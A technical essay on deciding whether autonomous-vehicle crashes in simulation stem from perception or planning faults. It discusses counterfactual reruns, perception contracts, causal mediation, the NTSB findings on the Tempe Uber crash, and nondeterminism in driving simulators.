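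This perfect score shows only that braking from that moment would have avoided the crash. Suppose the planner chose a reasonable trajectory, but perception had placed a pedestrian a metre to the left of her true position. Braking would have saved her too, although the planner wasn't at fault. Planning and control also received the same replacement, so the reruns cannot distinguish planning failures from control failures. Wang and colleagues don't report whether braking would have prevented the crashes they attributed to perception or prediction. If it would have, the 100 per cent score would be no evidence for the verdicts.

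The score probably also depends on the type of crash. A car half a second from a stationary obstacle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is travelling at less than 8 metres per second. Wang and colleagues tested merging, leaving a highway and turning at junctions, where a short delay may be enough to let another car pass. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts objects into the ego vehicle's path, found more crashes that braking could not prevent. With half a second's warning, braking at up to 8 metres per second squared was not enough in 22 per cent of samples in one of its two datasets and 28 per cent in the other.

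Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision, so Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, used a second planner instead. They tested a simple rule-based planner at simulated junctions, with correct information about the other cars. After each collision, they went back two seconds and tried up to 100 combinations of settings for the same planner. If none worked, they switched to a different planner, which compared 30 random actions at each step and chose the one with the lowest estimated collision risk.

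| Result | Collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New settings avoided it | 241 | 47% |
| Only the different planner avoided it | 136 | 27% |
| Neither avoided it | 134 | 26% |

This division helps with repairs because it separates crashes that better settings could prevent from those that may need a different design. In one case, the car ahead stopped at a corner. The planner braked, then accelerated into the car because it considered only vehicles within a narrow angle. A wider angle would have prevented the crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could change the planner's behaviour elsewhere. The last row may also include avoidable crashes, since a better planner might have succeeded where both attempts failed.

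A tester can instead search for any safe trajectory. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define a scenario as avoidable if such a trajectory exists. In that trajectory, the ego vehicle must keep to its original actions until a short reaction time after the danger becomes observable (0.6 seconds in their main example). It must then stay on the road and avoid contact with other road users, except when another car hits it from behind.

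The search has an unfair advantage because it uses the other car's future movements. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested whether the ego vehicle could avoid the crash without that information, by braking in its lane after the same delay. It could in all 284 scenarios they checked, with a deceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared. A crash in such a scenario is hard to excuse if the other car was in the planner's object list.

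Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a simple formula instead of a search. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres

At 15 metres per second, the formula gives a distance of 18.8 metres. It omits reaction time and doesn't test whether the car could reach the free space. Ghazal and colleagues counted 40 per cent of collisions as avoidable in one setup and 80 per cent in another, where the ego vehicle followed a different speed policy. They describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault, because it shows only that some generic controller had enough room or time to avoid the collision.

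All of these stand-ins use the true positions of other road users, either while driving or to decide when to brake. If the original planner had a wrong object list, a successful rerun therefore differs from the original run in both the planner's information and its behaviour. Changing only the behaviour requires replacing the planner while keeping the real perception module.

### The case against each module

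The planner from the earlier braking examples drives at 15 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 45 metres to stop. Suppose a stopped car comes into view 50 metres ahead. Perception misses it for 0.4 seconds and takes another 0.1 seconds to deliver the object list. By then the ego vehicle is 42.5 metres away, and it hits the stopped car at 3.9 metres per second.

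With ground-truth perception, the ego vehicle would have stopped 5 metres short, so replay attributes the crash to perception. MoDitector would probably attribute it to planning, as in case A, because the object list includes the stopped car by the last half second before the crash.

The planning team can argue that a planner can only respond to what it receives. If it had to be safe no matter what perception missed, the car could never move, because any lane that looks empty might contain an undetected pedestrian. Precautions against different errors can also conflict. A planner that ignores objects until they have appeared in several frames will brake less often for false detections, but it will brake later for real pedestrians.

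The perception team can reply that every detector sometimes misses an object for a few frames, and that the planner's developers knew this. A planner that is safe only with perfect input isn't safe in the conditions it was built for. In this example, slightly harder braking or a lower speed would have prevented the crash, and further work on the detector won't eliminate every short miss.

I find the perception team's argument more convincing for errors that occur in ordinary driving, and the planning team's more convincing for rare or extreme errors.

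 The difficulty is to say where ordinary errors end, and two studies of planners under realistic detector errors show why.

### Planners under realistic detector errors

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that seem harmless by the usual measures but still cause a crash. They tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. To imitate realistic errors, they trained a model on the mistakes that BEVFusion, a camera and lidar detector, made on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. They then tuned the driving system until it had no collisions in 100 runs per scenario with errors sampled at random from this model. This is a modest standard, since a system that crashed in 2 per cent of such runs would still pass about one time in eight.

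The search for harmful errors had three steps:

1. Remove one vehicle from perception's output for the whole run, and see whether the ego vehicle crashes.
2. If it does, find a much shorter gap in the detections that still causes a crash.
3. Replace some of the remaining misses with slightly displaced detections, and keep each change that improves the perception score without preventing the crash.

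The score in the table below has a maximum of 1 and penalises long uninterrupted misses:

| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Left turn | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

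Most of these error sequences scored higher than BEVFusion did on any nuScenes validation recording. The scores are inflated, though, because the search added no phantom objects and left sizes and velocities correct. They are also averages, so they don't show that the errors were concentrated in the moments when the ego vehicle was close to the other car.

Such crashes may be rare in practice. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the errors, most of the crashes soon disappeared, so a real detector would have to produce almost the same sequence of errors to cause them. The researchers could not calculate how likely that is.

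The planner may not have been at fault in every case, either. Some of the error sequences shifted a car's detected position a little further in each frame, which misled the tracker. The object list may therefore have been badly wrong even though each detection was nearly right.

Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, built a more realistic error model that can produce phantom and duplicate detections and give similar errors to neighbouring objects, such as a row of parked cars. They trained versions of it to imitate three camera-based detectors on nuScenes. The planner had learned from human driving using each detector's actual output, so it had already encountered that detector's ordinary mistakes.

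With the real output of one detector, BEVFormer, 3.20 per cent of the planned trajectories led to a collision within three seconds. With the most likely errors from the model, the figure was 3.36 per cent. Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for harmful errors, and limited how far the search could move from the most likely ones:

| Limit on the search | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4.47% |
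| 2 standard deviations | 5.27% |
| 3 standard deviations | 6.20% |

The last figure is 85 per cent higher than 3.36, but even then the errors remained plausible. The errors that caused collisions were no larger than those DETR3D, another of the detectors, made on the same recordings.

This is good evidence that the planner is sensitive to ordinary-sized errors, but it doesn't show how often a car would crash. The test was open-loop, so the planner could not correct its trajectory when the next object list arrived. Hanselmann and colleagues also give no collision rate for a true object list, so some of the original 3.20 per cent may not have been caused by perception errors.

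Some later work focuses on designing for such failures rather than finding them. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) argues that driving policies should account for perception errors. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that most existing controller designs handle only normally distributed errors or one kind of uncertainty, and lack formal verification. *Shift & Drift* (2026), a robustness benchmark for planners, simulates inaccurate execution of the planned trajectory rather than detector errors, so it doesn't establish which perception errors a planner should tolerate.

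### A contract between perception and planning

The two teams can settle this in advance by agreeing which errors the planner must tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a formal version of this agreement, called a perception contract, with two conditions. The real perception module's output must stay within the range that the contract allows, at least in a specified part of the environment. The whole system must also remain safe when the contract replaces the real module. Researchers have used such contracts to prove, for example, that a car with camera-based lane keeping stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies them to automated landing.

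For the stopped car, a small contract might look like this:

- **Perception:** A vehicle in clear view is never missing from the object list for more than 0.5 seconds at a time. Its reported distance is wrong by at most 1 metre, and the list arrives at most 0.2 seconds late.
- **Planning:** As long as perception keeps to these limits, the ego vehicle does not hit a stationary vehicle that comes into view at least 50 metres ahead, at speeds of up to 15 metres per second.

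In the worst case that the contract allows, the ego vehicle travels 15 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 10.5 metres before the stopped car appears in the list, and the list shows the car 1 metre too far away. The planner must therefore be able to stop within 50 − 10.5 − 1 = 38.5 metres. The planner that needs 45 metres violates the contract, even though it is safe with perfect perception. A planner that brakes harder, at 4 metres per second squared, needs 35.6 metres and complies.

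The verdict for a particular crash depends on whether perception kept to its limits. The table assumes a delay of 0.1 seconds and no position error:

| Length of the miss | Gentle planner (needs 45 m) | Firmer planner (needs 35.6 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s (listed at 42.5 m) | Crash: planning at fault | Stops 6.9 m short |
| 1.2 s (listed at 30.5 m) | Crash: both at fault | Crash: perception at fault |

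The 0.4-second miss is within the contract's limit, so the planner is at fault for the crash, although ground-truth replay would attribute it to perception. The 1.2-second miss exceeds that limit, so perception is at fault with any planner.

To check whether planning is also at fault after the longer miss, the tester can rerun the scenario with the miss shortened to the permitted 0.5 seconds. The stopped car then appears at 41 metres. The gentle planner still crashes, so it would have failed even if perception had met the contract. The firmer planner stops in time. This rerun replaces perception's errors with the largest permitted miss instead of removing them.

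The same calculation shows whether a contract is realistic. If D is the distance at which the car comes into view, d the planner's stopping distance, e the position error and v the speed, the longest miss the planner can tolerate is

(D − d − e) / v − delay

Under the contract's limits for position and delay, this is 0.69 seconds for the firmer planner but only 0.07 seconds for the gentle one. At 10 object lists per second, the gentle planner could not tolerate missing even one. No perception team could reasonably agree to that, so the planner has to change.

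The contract above still has gaps. It limits the length of each miss but not the number, so a car could reappear for a single frame and then be missed again. It also doesn't limit velocity errors, which a misled tracker might produce in crashes like those in Sadeghi and colleagues' work. To find the errors that matter, *The missing link* (2021) suggests that developers specify which sequences of perception errors would lead to each dangerous behaviour, such as turning across the path of an oncoming car. They can then write limits that exclude those sequences.

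Developers can also give the planner the error limits while it drives. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a model that turns each perception estimate into a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. A quadcopter landed safely when its controller used these sets, but a controller without them failed.

### When nobody wrote a contract

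Without a written contract specifying which perception errors the planner must handle, whether a failure is attributed to perception or planning depends on the test used. Ground-truth replay in effect treats any perception error as a fault, while the immediate-braking test attributes to planning every crash that braking could have prevented.

Some researchers set their own limit on missed detections. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable only if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90 per cent of the last 60 frames, or 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. The car in that study travels at 3 metres per second, so it covers 0.9 metres during the 0.3 seconds of misses this allows. At 15 metres per second it would cover 4.5 metres, so a limit that is reasonable for a slow car may be too generous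 for a faster one.

A tester can also base a limit on perception's usual performance, such as the duration of a missed detection that is exceeded in only 1 per cent of encounters. The data should come from ordinary drives, because a falsifier's failed scenarios contain unusually harmful errors. The tester should choose the percentage before looking at the crash, since a different choice could reverse the verdict.

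If the teams cannot agree on a limit, the tester can report how large an error the planner tolerates. In the example with the 0.1-second delay and no position error, perception missed the stopped car for 0.4 seconds. The gentle planner tolerates a miss of up to 0.23 seconds, and the firmer one up to 0.86 seconds. For a real planner, the tester could find these figures by rerunning the simulation with misses of different lengths, and both teams could use them as a starting point for a contract.

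## What happens when perception errors and planner behaviour shape each other over time?

In most of the braking examples so far, perception made one error, the planner responded once and the run ended. In a longer closed-loop run, correcting one object list can change every later one.

### The loop in three equations

Let x(t) be the state of the simulated world at step t, meaning the position and speed of the ego vehicle and every other road user. Perception computes the object list o(t) from x(t) and its memory m, which holds the tracks. The planner computes a command u(t) from the object list and its own memory q, which might hold a decision to let a pedestrian cross first. The simulator then moves the world forward by one step:

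(o(t), m(t)) = P(x(t), m(t − 1))

(u(t), q(t)) = D(o(t), q(t − 1))

x(t + 1) = W(x(t), u(t))

P stands for perception, D for the planner (including prediction) and W for the simulated world. For simplicity, we assume that control and localization are perfect and that random influences are the same in every run.

Ground-truth replay replaces o(t) with T(x(t)), the true object list for the current state. Perception's error at step t is the difference between the two:

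e(t) = o(t) − T(x(t))

Suppose a tester corrects only the perception output at step 5, o(5). The planner may now brake, in which case the state x(6) differs from its value in the failed run and perception receives different images. Perception errors from step 6 onwards can then differ too, even though the perception module is unchanged.

A correction that makes the car drive more cautiously may make later object lists worse. For example, a low sun might blind the camera along 20 metres of road. At 20 metres per second, the car crosses this stretch in one second and, at 10 object lists per second, misses the car ahead in 10 of them. A tracker that retains objects for up to 15 missed detections would still retain the car ahead. If an earlier correction has slowed the car to 10 metres per second, the crossing takes two seconds and produces 20 missed detections, so the tracker drops the car ahead.

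### Five ways to correct the object list

A tester can correct perception in several ways, which differ in what they keep from the failed run. In the table, a subscript 0 marks values recorded in that run:

| Design | Object list that the planner receives | What stays as recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Truth throughout | T(x(t)) at every step | The scenario's settings |
| Truth from step k | Real perception before k, T(x(t)) from k on | Everything before k, including both memories |
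| Truth in a window | T(x(t)) for a limited time, real perception before and after | Everything before the window |
| Recorded errors on the new path | T(x(t)) + e₀(t) | Perception's errors, but not the car's path |
| Truth on the log | T(x₀(t)) at every step | The paths of the car and all other road users |

A rerun with ground truth throughout shows whether the crash would have happened without any perception errors. The result can be misleading when an early error only affected the car's timing. Suppose a phantom object makes the car brake for three seconds, and the car then reaches a junction just as a cyclist rides out, and they collide. With ground truth throughout, the car passes the junction before the cyclist arrives. The phantom was a but-for cause of the crash, but only because it delayed the car, as a red light further back would have. If the correction starts after the phantom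 braking, the car reaches the junction at the same time as in the original run, so the rerun tests how the planner handles the cyclist.

A window is useful for testing one suspicious period, such as half a second in which a pedestrian's track disappeared. The real perception module should keep running in the background during the window, or its tracks will be out of date when the planner starts using them again.

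Adding the recorded errors to the truth reproduces the failed run if nothing else changes. This is useful when the tester also changes the planner, because both planners then face the same errors. A missing object has no perceived value from which to calculate an error by subtraction, so the tester needs a rule such as "an object missing at step t of the recorded run is also missing at step t of the replay". In the sun example, the recorded errors would also end after one second, even if the slower car was still in the glare.

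Giving the planner ground truth while replaying the recorded log is an open-loop test. It cannot prevent the crash because the car follows its recorded path whatever the planner outputs, but it shows when correct information would first have changed the plan. After that step, the results are harder to interpret because the car's recorded motion no longer matches the planner's commands.

### Total and direct effects

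Medical researchers have a similar problem with treatments that continue over time, because an early dose can change how the patient responds to a later one. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a survey of work by a pioneer of this field, explains that every notion of a direct effect concerns whether the outcome would have differed if an earlier cause had been different and a later one had "remained unchanged". The notions differ in how they define "unchanged".

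One of them, the controlled direct effect, asks whether the first of two treatments makes any difference if everybody receives the second. To apply it to replay, treat the correction before step k as the first treatment and the correction from k onwards as the second:

| | Real perception from k on | True perception from k on |
|---|---|---|
| **Real perception before k** | The failed scenario | Truth from step k |
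| **True perception before k** | Truth in a window | Truth throughout |

If the car drives safely with ground truth throughout but not with ground truth only from step k, perception errors before k contributed to the failure. Either the car was already in a bad position by step k, or one of the memories contained something wrong.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first presented in 2001), Pearl (2013) distinguishes this controlled direct effect from a natural direct effect. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when she receives a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The total effect of the drug is that she recovers. Its natural direct effect is zero, because her aspirin is held at the amount she would have taken without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect depends on the aspirin dose the experimenter chooses, and is not zero if she gets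 aspirin whether or not she receives the drug.

In a rerun, the drug corresponds to a correction in a window and the aspirin to perception's later errors. If real perception takes over again after the window, the rerun measures the total effect. If the tester instead adds the recorded errors to the ground truth after the window, it measures the natural direct effect. These effects can have opposite signs. In the sun example, slowing the car gives it more time to stop but also lengthens the period in which perception misses the car ahead. Pearl mentions a case with the same structure, in which a birth-control pill was suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevented pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis.

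Giving the planner ground truth while replaying the log also measures a direct effect, but on the plan instead of the crash. This replay keeps the car at its recorded positions and changes only the information the planner receives.

Natural direct effects are hard to measure in people because, as Pearl notes, researchers would have to test the same person with and without the treatment. A developer can do the equivalent in a simulator by running the same scenario twice, but not with only recordings of ordinary drives. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2017) explain in *Mediation analysis with time varying exposures and mediators* that data cannot identify natural effects when the treatment changes something that influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome. The car's speed is such a factor, since it affects both later detection errors and the chance of a crash. VanderWeele and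 Tchetgen Tchetgen propose drawing the intermediate variable at random from its distribution under a given treatment. The equivalent for driving would be to draw errors from many uncorrected runs instead of repeating the errors from one.

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, add the practical condition that it must be clear how somebody could carry out the intervention. Replaying a recorded error does not always meet this condition. If perception missed a pedestrian because a truck hid her, but the car has a clear view of her from its new path, repeating the miss tests a situation that could hardly occur.

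Treating the difference between two of these effects as a module's share of the blame requires care. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows why. It studies decisions by several agents over time, such as a clinician and an AI assistant treating a simulated patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, the researchers estimate that a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have had an 82 per cent probability of leading to success. They attribute 45.6 per cent of this effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54.4 per cent to changes in the patient's condition.

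Such shares can't always be calculated by adding the effect measured with all later actions fixed as recorded to the effect that passes only through later actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the sum doesn't always equal the total effect. In their correct formula, the second part starts from the changed run and measures how much of the effect would disappear if the patient's condition had not responded to the choice. A tester who fixes the planner's later commands as recorded would face the same problem, so reporting the outcome of each rerun is safer than converting the outcomes into percentages.

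### When a later correction is safer than an earlier one

Wan and colleagues' binary search for the decisive message assumes that the outcome changes only once, from safe to crash, as the correction starts later. That assumption fails in the following example.

An elderly pedestrian crosses the road at 0.6 metres per second and needs 4 seconds to cross the strip that the ego vehicle will use. The ego vehicle is 5 metres long and drives at 20 metres per second. Real perception lists her as standing still at the roadside, so the planner holds the car's speed, and the front of the car reaches her path just as she steps into the strip.

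With a correct object list, the planner chooses between two responses and keeps to its choice:

- **Yield:** If the car is at least 60 metres from her path, it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared.
- **Pass:** If the car is closer, it accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared to get past before she steps out.

The planner has a fault. Its limit of 60 metres would be right for braking at 3.3 metres per second squared, but at 2.5 the car needs 20² / (2 × 2.5) = 80 metres to stop. To pass in time, it must gain 5 metres, its own length, before she steps out. That takes 2 seconds, because ½ × 2.5 × 2² = 5, so it must begin at least 40 metres away. The result depends on when the correction starts:

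| Correction starts at | Planner's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 m | Yield | Safe: stops 11 m short |
| 71 m | Yield | Crash: hits her at 6.7 m/s |
| 51 m | Pass | Safe: 3.1 m past her path when she steps out |
| 31 m | Pass | Crash: still in her path when she steps out |

Between 80 and 60 metres, braking only delays the car until the pedestrian is in front of it. Without the correction, the car would have arrived just as she stepped out, and with a later correction it would have passed ahead of her. A falsifier that checks only for collisions counts the run as safe, even though passing a pedestrian at over 26 metres per second is terrible driving.

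Suppose a tester applies the binary search. Perception sends a message every 2 metres, and the recording starts when the car is 119 metres away. The first rerun corrects the messages from 61 metres onwards and ends in a crash, so the search moves to earlier messages and selects the one at 81 metres. If the recording starts at 99 metres instead, the first rerun corrects the messages from 51 metres onwards and is safe, so the search moves to later messages and selects the one at 41 metres. The crash is the same in both cases, but including 20 more metres of uneventful driving at the start changes which message the search selects.

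Both messages satisfy Wan and colleagues' formal definition, which requires only that starting at the selected message is safe and starting one message later is not. But their explanation describes the last message whose correction could have prevented the violation, and only the one at 41 metres fits.

The complete pattern is more useful to a developer than either message. As in case A, giving the planner ground truth throughout the run prevents the crash and so hides the planner's fault, but the crash at 71 metres reveals it.

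To find such patterns, a tester can first try starting points at regular intervals, then search between any two neighbours with different outcomes. In the longer recording, an interval of half a second requires 12 reruns. Each change of outcome then lies within five messages and takes two or three more reruns to narrow down. This method needs more reruns than the binary search, which takes six, and it can still miss a safe or dangerous period shorter than half a second.

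The tester could need fewer closed-loop reruns by first running the planner on the recorded log with ground-truth perception. At each recorded step, the tester gives the planner the true object list, sets its memory to what it was in the failed run, and saves the resulting plan. A single pass through the log produces the first plan for all 60 possible starting points. Comparing each plan with the pedestrian's true path shows where the planner would yield or pass, and roughly where it would fail. This works only if the plans extend far enough into the future and the pedestrian doesn't react to the car, so the tester should confirm the changes in outcome with closed-loop reruns.

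### Errors that stay in memory

If the car still crashes when the correction starts at step k, it may have been too late to stop, or one of the memories may still have contained an earlier error.

Suppose the tracker estimates that a car is stationary when it is moving at 10 metres per second. With every new detection, the tracker moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the measured speed. If the tester corrects only the detections, the estimate rises to 6.7 metres per second after 5 detections and 8.9 after 10. At 10 detections per second, the planner works with a noticeably wrong speed for about a second after the correction. Replacing the tracker's output with true tracks removes the error immediately. If the self-driving car crashes with true detections but not with true tracks, both starting at step k, the difference is due to the tracker's memory of earlier detections.

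A planner's memory can preserve correct information as well as errors. In the pedestrian example, suppose the tester supplies ground truth for only one second, starting at 91 metres, and the planner decides to yield. Real perception then takes over and again lists the pedestrian as standing still. The planner keeps to its decision, so it continues braking and stops 11 metres short.

A planner without this memory would brake for one second and then, with no remaining reason to yield, accelerate back to 20 metres per second. This puts it only 2.5 metres behind its position in the failed run, so it arrives an eighth of a second later and still hits her. The same thing can happen when an unstable object list makes a planner switch between yielding and passing. Either choice might have worked, but alternating between them leaves the car close to where it would have been anyway.

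To test whether the planner's memory contributed to the crash, the tester can compare two reruns that both give the planner ground-truth objects from step k onward. The first starts with the memory from the failed run. The second starts with memory rebuilt by replaying the few seconds of the log before k and giving the planner the true objects. If only the second run is safe, the memory from the failed run was a but-for cause of the crash. The rebuilt memory may include a decision to brake that the recorded car never carried out, so the tester should check that the memory is consistent with the car's actual speed.

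### The Tempe crash

The fatal Uber crash described earlier, which happened in Tempe, Arizona, is a real case of errors in memory. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, includes the driving system's record of how it classified the pedestrian and where it expected her to go. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, slightly earlier than the first lidar detection at 5.2 seconds:

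| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
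| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

In terms of the equations, each change of class erased the part of m that contained her movement across the road.

Keeping the history might still not have been enough. The system assigned each object a probable goal, and for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the system had classified her the same way long enough to have a short history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. It had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's speed, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did in her case.

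The design of the emergency response caused a further delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. After that second, the system would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The operator had been looking down and did not steer until 0.02 seconds before the impact.

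The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the suppression mattered. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at

19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared

This exceeds the limit of 7. If Uber had removed only the suppression, the system would still have concluded that it could not prevent the collision, and would have sounded the alert and begun slowing gradually one second earlier. If it had also been allowed to brake only to reduce the impact, the impact speed would have been roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39, because the braking built up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later permitted (20 metres per second cubed), the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 miles per hour. These estimates ignore the pedestrian's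 movement during the extra time before the car reached her.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the crash would have been prevented if the system had consistently recognized the pedestrian from a certain moment on. Under the original braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so that moment was roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, the system predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. A correct prediction then would therefore have been early enough to prevent the crash without emergency braking.

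### Which reruns would separate the factors?

The NTSB gives three reasons why the system could not predict the pedestrian's path: it misclassified her, it discarded her tracking history, and it did not consider that a pedestrian might cross there. The explanation is convincing, but it doesn't establish whether correcting one of these would have been enough. The following reruns would help to separate them from each other and from the emergency rules:

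| What the tester changes | Result reported by the NTSB? |
|---|---|
| Class: "pedestrian" throughout | No |
| History: kept when the class changes | No |
| Goals: crossing away from a crosswalk added | No |
| Predicted path: correct, with the original emergency rules | No |
| Emergency rules: no suppression, braking to reduce an impact, faster build-up | No |
| Volvo's own emergency braking switched on | Partly |
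| All of Uber's later changes together | Yes |

Some of these changes overlap. Classifying her as a pedestrian throughout would also preserve her history, because the class would never change. If that rerun was safe, it would not show whether the correct class or the preserved history had helped. Keeping the history with the original classes would test the history separately. Adding the new goal alone would probably change nothing, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian and so would not have used it. A tester should therefore try combinations as well. Changing or keeping each of class, history, goals and emergency rules gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The NTSB reports the outcomes of two, the actual crash and, approximately, the version with everything changed.

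For that version, Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. According to Uber, the new software would have correctly recognized the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation indicates that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which of them were necessary. If the new software recognized her that early and didn't change its classification afterwards, it may never have needed the new rule about history. Braking that early didn't require the new emergency rules either.

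The two NTSB documents describe this simulation differently. The accident report refers to a simulation of the crash circumstances with the pedestrian's known positions, while the technical report refers to a simulation of the recorded sensor data. If Uber only ran the new software on the recording, the test was open-loop, and the conclusion that the car would have stopped required an additional calculation. That conclusion would still be safe, since a car with 4 seconds' warning at that speed has almost twice the distance it needs to stop.

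Volvo's simulation tested the car's factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. It assumed ideal sensors and tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and direction. The system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. In those 17, slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to walk out of its path. An open-loop test would have missed this because the car would have arrived at its recorded time. But Volvo replaced both the perception and the response, so the result can't show how Volvo's braking system would have performed with Uber's changing classifications.

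Most of the missing reruns could begin with the original recording. The car's speed stayed close to 44 miles per hour from the first detection until shortly before the emergency, so the system's errors had hardly affected what its sensors recorded. A tester could run each modified version on the recorded sensor data until it first planned to brake or steer differently. After that, the recording would no longer match the car's position, and a simulator would have to generate the remaining sensor data.

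## How many reruns does a verdict need?

A rerun can end differently from the failed run even if the tester changes nothing. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Apollo drives around a stationary car and comes to a traffic light where another car is waiting. In 4 of 20 runs, Apollo turned left from the wrong lane, cut across the waiting car and hit it. In the other 16, it stopped behind the car. If a falsifier caught one of the four crashes, a rerun with any module replaced would have an 80 per cent chance of being safe, even if the replacement had no effect.

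### Why identical settings give different runs

Apollo's modules exchange messages without waiting for one another. When planning starts a cycle, it uses the latest message it has received from each of the others. Suppose an object list arrives every 100 milliseconds. If planning starts just before a new list arrives instead of just after, its information is 100 milliseconds older, and at 20 metres per second the car covers 2 metres in that time.

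Processor load also matters. If the simulated clock follows real time, a slower module lets the car travel further before the next plan arrives. Huai and colleagues found that Apollo's planning module, which normally took about 220 milliseconds, took another 50 when it also saved its inputs. A tool that records or replaces messages can therefore alter the run it is meant to study. Replacing perception may instead reduce delays, because the computer no longer runs perception's neural networks.

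The simulator also adds variation. CARLA is built on a game engine, and *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) traces differences between repeated runs to that engine. The engine divides its calculations among parallel threads, whose order can vary. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c). A tiny difference in another car's position can then grow into a different traffic situation.

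Simulators also use random numbers, for example to decide how other drivers behave. Fixing the seed, which determines the sequence of random numbers, should make these choices repeatable. But *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA move at random even with a fixed seed.

### How often the outcome changes

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes ten times in CARLA with an end-to-end driving model. The number of violations differed between runs on 96 routes (44 per cent). That figure overstates how often a crash turns into a pass, because a change from one collision to two also counts, and the violation that varied most was driving too slowly.

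They also report that the similarity between two runs fell below 10 per cent within 12 seconds. This figure exaggerates the difference because it is the product of about 480 separate comparisons. An average similarity of 99.5 per cent in each would be enough to produce it. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator without pedestrians, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios had varying results, though with a different driving system.

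In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each random test ten times. They counted changes between pass and fail separately from variation in measurements such as the smallest distance to another car. The verdict on keeping a safe distance from other vehicles changed in 6 per cent of tests with Pylot in CARLA, and in 74 per cent with the BeamNG simulator's built-in driving system. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 tests with varying results and found physically impossible behaviour in only one, so a tester can't dismiss the variation as glitches.

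The 6 per cent for Pylot is a share of all 1,000 tests, but only 66 of them violated the distance requirement in at least one of ten runs. The verdict changed between runs in 64 tests. If both counts refer to the same runs, as the matching totals for BeamNG suggest, only 2 tests failed every time.

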